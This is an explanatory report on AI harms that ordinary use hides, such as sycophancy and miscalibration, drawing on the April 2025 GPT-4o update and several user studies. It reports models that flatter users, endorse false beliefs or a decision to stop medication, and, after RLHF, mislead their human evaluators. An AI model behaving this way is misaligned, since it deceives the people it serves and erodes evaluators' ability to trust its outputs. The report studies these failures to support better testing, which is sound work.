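# Which AI harms go undertested because detecting them needs specialised evaluations

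## Harms that users cannot see in ordinary use

A latent harm is a harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system that users are unlikely to notice in ordinary use, or unlikely to trace back to the system. These systems are mostly chatbots and assistants that run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text how to reply to what a user types. Many faults in such products are found because somebody complains. When a chatbot insults a customer, the customer knows it at once and can send the developer a screenshot. When code written by an assistant crashes, the programmer sees the error message.

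Two other faults, miscalibration and sycophancy, leave no such trace. A model is miscalibrated when its stated confidence differs systematically from its accuracy, for example when only 80% of the answers it gives as 90% certain are right. A user who gets one of the wrong answers has no reason to doubt it. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or yielding to a user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with her sister and asks who was in the wrong. The model warmly takes her side, and she is glad of the advice, but it would have taken her sister's side just as warmly had the sister written instead.

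This kind of silence seems to be common. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Of the conversations labelled as failures, 79% were invisible failures, in which the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. The share falls to half in conversations where the user wrote more than once. An invisible failure is not quite the same as a latent harm, since some of the silent users had surely noticed the problem. A developer who relies on complaints will miss both the problems that users don't notice and those they notice but don't report.

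### Why ordinary use hides a harm

Ordinary use can hide a harm for five different reasons, and several of them may apply to the same harm.

Users often cannot check a chatbot's answer about a drug interaction or a clause in a lease, because they lack the knowledge that they are asking for. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 novices two chatbots to help them repair faulty machine-learning programs, one of which was set up to go along with the novices' misconceptions. The novices did worse with that chatbot, yet 71% noticed no difference between the two. The sample is tiny, but novices commonly use chatbots for this kind of help.

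Other harms stay hidden because users like the replies that cause them and so seldom complain. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. People rated replies that endorsed one side's conduct in a conflict as better than replies that did not, trusted the model behind them more and were more willing to use it again.

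Some faults exist only as a pattern across many responses. Reference letters for candidates called Emily and Ahmed may each be good but show a bias when compared. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave a model 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair telling one conflict from its two opposing sides. Without any special instructions, the model cleared both sides in about a quarter of the pairs. Someone who read only the reply to their own story would have had no reason to suspect this. Overconfidence is also hard to detect from a few responses. Over 20 answers given as 90% certain, a well-calibrated model makes two mistakes on average and a model with 80% accuracy makes four, but the worse model will make two or fewer by luck about one time in five. Even a user who could mark every answer would therefore need far more than 20 to tell the two models apart reliably.

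A harm may also depend on conditions that rarely arise. If a fault occurs in one message per million, a person who sends 20 messages a day would encounter it, on average, once in 137 years. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to an estimate that Potts and Sudhof cite, and at that volume the fault would occur 2,600 times a day. People who are looking for errors can miss rare conditions too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), students who were asked to judge programs written by a model tended to try two or three simple inputs on each. Some of the programs passed all the students' tests and were still wrong.

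Finally, users can miss harms that build up slowly or fall on someone else. A person who takes every worry to a chatbot, and over a year stops taking any to friends, has no single moment at which to object. One experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested whether flattery made talking with someone they knew seem like more effort to participants, who first discussed a personal problem with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. A third party who is harmed may never see the conversation and has no way to rate the chatbot's response. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice left people less willing to apologise or make amends after a quarrel, which also harms the other person in the quarrel.

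### Latency is a matter of degree

Whether a harm is latent depends on what the observer knows and can check. A pharmacist would catch a wrong dose that a patient accepts. Programmers can run the code an assistant gives them, and Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, which they attribute to expert users being able to verify the result. A chatbot's developer can search the records of millions of conversations and see patterns that no single user could.

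Whether users notice a harm also depends on the size of the effect. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), about 1,000 people saw replies that ranged from critical to gushing. Their trust in the assistant and their rating of its competence rose as the replies went from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, then fell when support became open flattery. This fits the best-known case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update flattered users so heavily that OpenAI saw the problem within days and withdrew it, as *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts. A milder version might have stayed in the product indefinitely.

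Users cannot be relied on to notice even gross flattery, though. Naveed and Fain instructed one version of their assistant to put agreement ahead of accuracy, and participants rated it about as highly as the ordinary version. It is unclear why these results differ from Yu and Rau's. Flattery may be easier to spot from the outside, as Yu and Rau's participants read ready-made replies to scenarios, whereas Naveed and Fain's held live conversations about their own opinions. But Cheng and colleagues found that people liked flattery in both kinds of setting.

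### How training on ratings can reward what pleases

Mild, persistent flattery comes partly from how developers turn a language model into an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score replies by how likely people are to prefer them. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring replies more often. This method rewards truth only to the extent that raters recognise and prefer it. If they even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model will score those replies higher.

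Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a leaning grows. They found that when a user holds a false belief, even light training makes endorsement more common if replies that endorse the belief score higher on average than replies that correct it. In the idealised form of the method, training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the reply's score and β is how strongly the developer pushes towards high scores.

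Suppose a model endorses a false belief in 30% of its replies before training, and every endorsing reply scores one point more than every correcting reply. Training raises the share of endorsements to 54% with β at 1, and to 76% with β at 2. If the model had endorsed the belief only 1% of the time before training, the share would end up below 3% with β at 1. A small preference among raters can therefore produce a lot of flattery where the model was undecided, but little where it already gave the right answer almost every time.

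Training a model to please raters can make it more convincing as well as more flattering. When Wen and colleagues trained two small models of the time in this way, people approved more of the models' answers afterwards, although the answers were hardly more often correct.

Developers also rely on users' reactions when they decide what to release. In an A/B test, a developer gives two versions of a product to different users and compares their ratings and behaviour. These tests are good at finding what users dislike. But when users prefer the new version, the developer cannot tell from the ratings alone whether its answers are better or just more agreeable. If similar ratings were used in training, the same bias has affected both the training and the release decision.

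### Tests that look for a particular harm

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of how a model behaves in context. Many evaluations measure general ability, for instance at mathematics or coding. A targeted evaluation tests for one named behaviour or harm, with a stated measure and a comparison. For the quarrel between the sisters, the behaviour would be taking the side of whoever is writing. The measure could be the share of conflicts in which the model clears both parties, and the comparison could be an earlier version of the model, a competitor's model or the verdicts of human readers.

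Testers spend much of their effort writing the prompts, the messages they send to the model. Matched prompts differ in only one feature, so testers can attribute a difference in the responses to that feature. It may be a name in a job application, or the words "I wrote this" above a poem that the model has to assess. Prompts that tell a conflict from opposite sides match less closely, because the whole story has to change with the narrator.

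A test of this kind soon produces more responses than people can read, so testers often use an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's responses. Naveed and Fain used one to score replies to more than 8,000 prompts for each of four versions of their assistant. AI judges also make errors. Yu and Rau tried four judges, which ranked the study's five levels of flattery correctly but did not use the rating scale as people had. Yu and Rau advise checking a judge against human raters or several other models.

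First-party evaluation is testing by a system's developer, and third-party evaluation is testing by an outside body. Developers can test a model before its release, and only they have the records of how they made it, but outside bodies have less reason to withhold a bad result. When developers release a large new model, they commonly publish a system card, in which they report how they tested the model and what they found.

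### Untested, tested badly, or tested but unpublished

A hospital manager choosing an AI assistant for patients might find nothing about flattery in the supplier's system card. The manager couldn't tell whether nobody had tested for it, whether the supplier had found none in 50 easy prompts and thought the result too minor to report, or whether it had tested thoroughly and chosen not to publish the result.

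A harm is undertested if people test for it less often or less well than the likely damage warrants. There may have been no test at all, or only one with 50 easy prompts. If the supplier ran a sound test but did not publish the result, the harm is unreported rather than undertested, and the remedy is disclosure. A harm can also be undertested despite full reporting, because a system card may describe in detail a test that could never have caught the fault.

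Surveys of published documents have the same problem. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources, on how they reported seven kinds of social impact, including bias and privacy. A score of 0 meant that a source reported no evaluation, and a 3 meant that it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the test. They state that they scored the presence of reporting and did not judge whether the tests were sound. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it does not by itself prove that nobody ran an evaluation.

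Their ten interviews with developers suggest that companies sometimes stay silent deliberately. One interviewee described bias as "something we downplay", and another said companies "just don't report anything" about environmental impacts for fear of looking bad. OpenAI admitted to faults of the other two kinds in its account of the GPT-4o update. It had no release test that tracked sycophancy, and its behaviour tests were too narrow to catch it. Outsiders learned this only because the failure had become public.

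The hospital manager can learn more by asking the supplier which behaviours it tested for, how many prompts it used, what it compared the results against, and what result would have delayed the release. If the supplier will not answer, the manager still does not know whether a test exists, and would have to run one or pay someone else to do it.

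## What user ratings, complaints and standard release checks miss

An organisation that suspects a latent harm usually starts with the evidence it already has, such as complaints, ratings, figures on how often people come back, and the results of pre-release checks. OpenAI had all of these in April 2025, when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company later published an unusually detailed account of its checks, and journalists interviewed many of its staff, so outsiders can see what each check detected.

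### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By that spring OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, staff tested many small changes separately, combined them into a single model and then reviewed the result. OpenAI grouped these reviews into four types.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Responses to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
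| Spot checks by experts | How the model felt to experienced staff who spent a long time talking with it | Some testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm that a malicious user could do, plus responses on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side choices and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

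None of the offline evaluations tracked sycophancy, so good scores on them did not show whether the model flattered its users. A model can solve an equation correctly and still praise a hopeless business plan. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with users who meant harm and did not cover a friendly model talking to a contented user.

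The fault also came partly from combining changes that had each looked beneficial individually. The update changed how the model used feedback from users and its memory of earlier conversations, and how recent its data were. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If that early assessment is right, testing each change for flattery would not have been enough without also testing the finished model.

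*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said the version that OpenAI released, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The tests measured preference and return rates accurately, but they were not designed to measure flattery.

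Accounts differ on how clearly the experts warned of the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the testers had only an impression to set against the numbers that favoured release. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later called this the wrong decision. A method for testing sycophancy was already available, as its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation in 2022.

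The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies they reported, including praise for an absurd business idea and support for a user's decision to stop taking medication. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

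The public caught in two days what the A/B test had missed, probably in large part because the full release reached so many more people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is annoyed enough to protest in public. A trial on 100,000 people would then produce one protest, too few to noticeably change the average, while a full release would produce 5,000. People also posted screenshots, so a user who had been pleased to hear that her idea was brilliant could see that other users had been told the same about theirs.

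Complaints worked here because the flattery was obvious, but they worked much less well on the version that OpenAI restored as the default, a late-March update known internally as GG. OpenAI wanted to keep GG for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But GG had been in use for about four weeks without OpenAI being forced to withdraw it.

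OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, measured the remaining flattery by scoring a random sample of responses from early A/B tests of GPT-5's main model for sycophancy. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent among free users, and 75% less among paying users, than with the most recent GPT-4o. The exact size of the fall should be treated with some caution, because the figures are preliminary and come from the developer, which had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. The method is still worth copying, because OpenAI ran the same kind of trial as in April but scored the responses for sycophancy instead of relying on whether users liked them.

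After the April failure, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would build sycophancy evaluations into its process, give spot checks more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Georgetown Law pointed out at the end of July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them. The scores for GPT-5 appeared eight days later. Outside researchers have since found improvements too. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays two such results from the *Wall Street Journal*. In one, the non-profit laboratory Transluce found the later GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

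Disclosure of test results is still uneven. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI changed the model behind free ChatGPT to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than its three-week-old predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI's announcement contained no comparative results on flattery, so readers could not weigh the reduction in flattery against the loss of accuracy.

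### How many failures leave a sign

The GPT-4o episode is a single, spectacular case. Potts and Sudhof provide the fullest count of ordinary failures. Of their 100,000 conversations, 62,557 contained some kind of failure. The failure was visible in 7,632 of these (12%), meaning that the user corrected the model, complained or repeated the request. It was invisible in 49,368 (79%). The other 5,557 (9%) were mixed, with the user reacting to one problem and missing another. The 79% figure is easy to misread because it is a share of the conversations with failures, not of all conversations.

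Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system that relies on overt signs would catch just 12% of failures. That figure seems slightly low, because such a system would also flag the mixed conversations, raising the share to 21%, though it would find only part of what went wrong in them.

The count has several weaknesses. The conversations come from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. The sampled conversations are all in English, and the models are long out of date. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which they could have objected. The 50% figure for conversations with several messages is therefore the better guide for a product that people use in long exchanges.

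The labels are also open to doubt, because AI models assigned them. Three models first tagged each conversation for signs such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Claude Opus 4.6 then decided from a summary of the tags, without seeing the conversation, whether it had failed and how. A second model doing the same job agreed with it in 94% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84. But both models worked from the same summary. When the models judged the conversations directly, kappa fell to 0.62, and it was only 0.49 on whether a conversation contained a factual error. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations while designing the categories, but they report agreement only between models, not between models and people. Potts and Sudhof work at Bigspin AI, which has an interest in this kind of monitoring, although they have released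 their data and code for others to check.

Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models still had the problem by having four of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the prompts from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, a large improvement even allowing for possible bias from one new model grading its own answers. Potts and Sudhof add that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. This second finding is weak evidence because no user saw the new answers, so none could object to them. The experiment also doesn't show how newer models fail in long conversations.

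A developer should therefore not assume that 79% of its own product's failures leave no sign. If 1,000 conversations a week show signs of trouble, the true number of failures is about 4,800 if 21% of failures leave a sign, and 2,000 if half do. To find out which is closer, the developer has to have people with the relevant knowledge check a random sample of conversations, including ones that seemed to go well.

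### User approval as a measure of quality

Complaints depend on users making the effort to object. Ratings are easier to give, and developers collect them in enormous numbers, so they might reveal problems that complaints miss. Naveed and Fain tested this by comparing the ratings of several assistants with the assistants' accuracy.

The experiments used four personas built from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The objective persona was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, the soft-sycophantic one to be supportive and criticise only gently, and the hard-sycophantic one to agree even at the expense of the facts. The baseline had no such instructions. In one test, the model answered a question, and a user then repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed three policy topics with one of the personas, and another 198 used one for feedback on two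 emails they had written.

| Persona | Correct on neutral knowledge questions | Correct after pressure from a user | Discussions in which the participant's opinion changed | Average gain in email score (scale of 0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 36.1% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 37.7% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 35.7% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 38.9% | 0.24 |

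All four did about equally well on neutral questions, so the instructions had changed whether the model would stick to an answer rather than what it knew. Yet the people in the policy discussions liked the objective persona least. On five-point scales they gave it 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline. They also trusted it less than the baseline. Nobody could have told from the ratings Naveed and Fain collected that the hard-sycophantic persona ended up wrong nine times out of ten under pressure.

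A defender of ratings could use the last two columns of the table to argue that developers have no reason to avoid flattery if people enjoy it and it does no measurable damage. Opinions changed about equally often with every persona. The emails improved by similar amounts, and the final versions did not differ detectably in quality.

The tasks are part of the explanation. Whether governments should ban single-use plastics has no agreed correct answer for a flattering assistant to abandon, and most adults can write a complaint about a noisy neighbour with or without help. By contrast, Bo and colleagues had novices repair faulty programs and found that a sycophantic assistant led to worse work. The null result on the emails is still informative, because the confidence intervals rule out an average difference from the baseline of much more than 0.2 points in final quality, at least as scored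 by an AI grader. Flattery probably does little harm in some everyday tasks, but the ratings don't help a developer tell those tasks from the ones where it does harm.

The study doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and no participant chose between a true reply and a false one. They also couldn't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of manner. The objective persona may have scored badly because it came across as cold, in which case a developer could make it warmer and keep its accuracy. People's confidence in their opinion also fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% of those with the baseline. That may be a good result on a contested question, but few people will rate it highly.

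Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also found a preference for flattery. Its 500 participants talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to report that it gave the most objective advice. Some people can evidently tell the difference, but a developer that asks them only which chatbot they prefer will not find this out.

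### Users who do notice flattery

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied users who had noticed sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, covering the second half of 2025. The most common sign users noticed was stock praise at the start of a reply. Some users tested for sycophancy by submitting ideas they knew were weak, asking one question in several ways, pretending to be someone else, or giving the same prompt to a competitor's model. One person who was using ChatGPT to plan a start-up gave it deliberately bad business logic and found that it approved of everything.

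Most of these are small, targeted evaluations with a known answer or a built-in comparison. The people who ran them already suspected a problem and went beyond ordinary use to check for it. That fits the idea that sycophancy is a latent harm, which users can find, but mostly by testing for it.

Users who noticed a chatbot flattering them often told other users but not the developer. Noshin and colleagues describe people who wrote custom instructions asking for criticism, trained themselves to skip the compliments, switched to another company's chatbot, or stopped discussing personal matters with any chatbot. In the developer's records, the first two groups look like satisfied customers, and the other two look like people who lost interest.

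Some users wanted the flattery. Positive feelings about it appeared in roughly 10% of the discussions, about as often as serious concern. People dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem said the validation helped them, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Noshin and colleagues argue that developers should adapt this behaviour to its context rather than try to remove it altogether. Counting warm or agreeable replies is therefore too crude a measure, and tests have to specify the contexts in which agreement does harm.

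The study can't be used to estimate what share of users notice sycophancy. The researchers searched for posts with 73 sycophancy-related keywords, on a forum for people interested enough in ChatGPT to write about it, and estimated their percentages from word lists. Users' memories can also be unreliable. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and blamed the versions after May for the flattery, although the update that OpenAI had to withdraw came out in April.

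TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* found Reddit users divided over whether ChatGPT had stopped flattering people, was as bad as ever or had become harder to catch. Its reporter told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and in a fresh conversation that it had made them lonelier, asking each time whether it agreed. The first answer began "I agree with part of that" and the second "Broadly, yes." One pair of prompts proves very little, and ChatGPT may have agreed more with the second opinion because it is better supported. A few hundred such pairs would do more to settle the question than further debate among users.

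### What each signal is good for

Complaints are best at catching faults that are new, large and easy to recognise. They also supply realistic material for tests. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) describes OpenAI's factuality evaluation, which uses real conversations in which users had flagged an error. GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes on it as its predecessor. But such a test contains only errors that some user caught, so a model could make half as many mistakes on it while errors that nobody can check stay as common as before.

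Complaints can also push a developer towards the harm. Telecinco's *OpenAI apaga ChatGPT 4-o, su modelo más polémico por ser 'complaciente'* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, brought it back for paying subscribers because so many users protested, and removed it from ChatGPT for good only on 13 February 2026. A manager who only counted complaints would have concluded that the less flattering replacement was the faulty product.

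Low ratings are more reliable than high ones. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a reviewer can open that conversation and find out what. Ratings also work fairly well for things users can judge for themselves, such as whether a reply was clear, too long or rude. But a thumbs-up on a medical or legal answer mostly shows that the user liked it. Developers can learn more from ratings by asking about something specific, or by asking later, once the user knows whether the repair held or the claim succeeded. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but not with errors they never discover.

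Retention, the share of users who keep coming back, can be high because a product is useful or because it is hard to put down. The figures for HH could not show which was the case. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may simply use chatbots more, but it is reason enough not to treat a rise in daily use as proof that users are better off. If use jumps after a change to a model's personality, the developer should examine why people are coming back.

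Expert spot checks were the only one of OpenAI's four checks to pick up the problem before release. People who know a model well can notice a change that nobody thought to measure. But they cannot tell how often it happens, they read too few conversations to find rare faults, and colleagues can dismiss their impressions as a matter of taste. A developer can give their doubts more weight by deciding in advance who can delay a release, and by testing each doubt with a quick targeted evaluation. In April 2025, OpenAI could have written a few hundred prompts in which users describe weak business plans and rash decisions, run them on the old and new versions of GPT-4o, and counted the approving responses from each version.

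## Listing the possible harms and finding which have been tested

A developer can write a test like that only after somebody has thought of the harm. OpenAI's testers at least felt that something was off, whereas a buyer, or a developer planning a new product, often has no hint at all. They can still work out on paper which harms to worry about, and then find out which of these anyone has tested. The work has six steps:

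1. List what people will use the system for, and everyone whom each use affects.
2. For each use and each group of people, list what could go wrong.
3. Mark the harms that ordinary use would hide.
4. For each marked harm, look for a test that could measure it.
5. Look for a published result from such a test on the current version of the model.
6. Record what is missing.

### From uses to latent harms

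Suppose the hospital manager wants an assistant to answer patients' questions after they go home. The supplier's brochure lists two uses, explaining medicines and advising when to see a doctor. Patients will soon find others, such as pasting in blood results, asking whether they can stop a course of tablets early and, if they are lonely or frightened, talking to it late at night. The manager can learn about such uses from a short trial, the messages patients already send, and the nurses who answer the phone. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) recommend borrowing methods of this kind from fields that study how people use technology. They argue that testers who ignore the setting can measure only the harms they already expect.

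The list of people who could be harmed has to include more than the patient. A daughter who gives her father his tablets may act on an answer she never saw. If the assistant sends too many worried people to the emergency department, those already there wait longer without knowing why.

Pairing uses with people quickly produces a long list, though most pairs take only a moment to dismiss. The useful pairs yield several harms each. For example, when a patient asks whether she can stop her antibiotics, the assistant may give a wrong answer, sound certain when it is wrong, agree because she plainly hopes for a yes, or give worse advice if she writes poor English. Over months, she may come to ask no other source.

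Published lists of AI risks are more useful as a check at the end of this work than as a starting point, because their compilers had other purposes. Reuel and colleagues use seven headings: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They chose subjects that a developer controls and can often assess without knowing how customers will use the model. The seven don't include overconfidence, sycophancy or emotional reliance, so a manager who worked only from that list would miss them. Checking against the list at the end might still remind her of privacy, which a list built from patients' questions could easily omit.

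In the third step, the manager marks a harm if any of the five reasons applies: users cannot check the answer, they like the behaviour, the fault shows only across many responses, it arises only in rare conditions, or the damage builds slowly or affects someone else. The manager marks the overconfident answer about antibiotics because the patient cannot check it, and the agreeable answer because the patient likes it. The manager does not mark a reply in the wrong language, because the patient will notice at once and the hospital can rely on complaints.

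It helps if several people do the marking separately, including a professional and somebody with no training in the subject. Professionals find some mistakes so obvious that they may forget a patient would miss them. Doubtful cases are worth marking, because a harm marked by mistake takes only an hour or two of searching, while an unmarked one may never come up again.

### Looking for a usable test

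A usable test measures the harmful behaviour itself, in a setting close to the real one. Many published tests measure something related instead. Rauh and colleagues trace how this happened with two sets of sentences, Winogender and WinoBias. Researchers built them to test whether a program relies on gender stereotypes when it works out whom a pronoun refers to. In a sentence about a doctor and a nurse, for example, it might take "she" to mean the nurse. Developers later reused the sets to measure social bias in general, and the idea spread to tests of image generators. A model could do well on all of these and still give worse advice to patients who mention a disability. Of the 95 evaluations of stereotyping and toxic language that Rauh and colleagues found, 23% measured links between occupations and male or female gender. Age, religion, nationality and disability got much less attention.

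Those 95 came from a collection of more than 200 safety evaluations of generative AI published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which develops such systems, found three gaps. First, nearly all the evaluations dealt with text. Only four covered audio and none covered video, although systems that produced convincing speech already existed. Second, several kinds of harm had very few tests, including harms to human autonomy, such as a chatbot gaining a person's trust and then nudging them into something unsafe. Third, most tests examined only the model's output, not the people who used it or the wider effects on society.

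The collection's coverage ended almost three years ago, before the GPT-4o affair, and includes only publications in English. But its way of sorting tests by how much of the setting they cover is still useful. A tester can measure flattery from the model's replies alone. Emotional reliance is partly a change in the patient, so the replies can show at most whether the assistant encourages it. Somebody has to study patients to find out whether it happens. Longer waits in the emergency department would show up only in the hospital's own records. A manager who finds a test for a marked harm should therefore check whether the test covers the part of the setting where the harm occurs.

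When no suitable test exists, the tester can begin with what Rauh and colleagues call exploratory evaluation, open-ended probing that may suggest a more precise question. For example, posing as an anxious patient for an afternoon may show which replies are worth counting, though it won't measure how often they occur.

### Looking for a result on the current model

The next step is to find out whether anyone has run the test on the model the hospital would use. A matching name is not enough, since OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o through several updates. The model's instructions also matter, as Naveed and Fain's four assistants all ran on one model but differed enormously in how well they resisted pressure from a user. If the supplier has added its own instructions to another company's model, a published result for the bare model is not enough to show how the supplier's version behaves.

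The developer's system card is the natural place to look first, followed by any document from the supplier. For a conversational product, four subjects are worth looking up by name: sycophancy, calibration, emotional reliance and unequal treatment. Some results are easily mistaken for one of these:

- A score for factual accuracy gives the share of answers that were wrong, but not whether the model sounded sure of them.
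- A high rating for helpfulness may partly reflect flattery.
- Good responses to messages about suicide show how a model handles a crisis. They do not show whether it encourages a lonely patient to rely on it every day.
- A low score for stereotypes about occupations does not show that two patients with the same symptoms get the same advice.

Developers can report such things when they choose to. The sycophancy comparison in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is far more informative than a statement that the company checks for sycophancy. The hospital would still want to know how much sycophancy remained and whether it was worse in conversations about health.

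Developers run most of the tests in their system cards themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for leading models to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 by outside bodies, or just over two per card. The same few outside groups appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Such funding does not make a result wrong, but a buyer who wants independent evidence needs to know who paid. The mapping includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the true figures may differ somewhat.

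Outside evaluations may not cover everyday harms at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a growing field that still has only a few specialised private evaluators, often focused on particular risks, and a few government agencies. The private evaluators it names include SecureBio, known for work on biological threats, and Irregular, known for work on cyber security. Reuel and colleagues reviewed evaluations that developers had carried out jointly with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but excluded them from their survey because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. A system card can therefore include excellent outside testing of whether a model helps with weapons but no outside testing of whether it flatters users.

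Academic papers are the other main source, though they cover famous models more than others. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders most often evaluated American models, followed by Chinese ones, and that less prominent models got far less scrutiny. Results are also scattered across papers, websites and leaderboards. EvalEval, the research coalition behind *Introducing Evaluation Cards*, is trying to bring them together. Its community repository, Every Eval Ever, stores results from different sources in a common format, which should make this step quicker as the repository grows.

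### What developers report about social impact

Reuel and colleagues' survey gives the broadest measure of what a search of developers' documents will find, at least for its seven subjects. It scores reports from 0 to 3, where 0 means no mention, 1 means a vague mention such as "We check for X", and 2 means a concrete result without enough detail about the method. In the 2026 version, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

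Even 0.77 may be too high for the documents that developers publish at release. Weighting the survey's quarterly averages by the number of models gives about 0.56 for the 186 release reports, so the higher figure presumably includes material that developers published later.

The gap between developers and outsiders is real, but it comes partly from how Reuel and colleagues gathered the sources. They found outside papers by searching for work on each of the seven subjects, and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A paper included because it measured bias was almost bound to score well on bias. They included a developer's report whether or not it mentioned any of the subjects, and gave it 0 for each one it left out. The comparison therefore shows that outsiders describe their tests much more fully, but not that outsiders have tested every model or that their methods are better.

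Reporting on some subjects has also declined. Averaging the quarterly scores by year, again weighted by the number of models, gives these figures:

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

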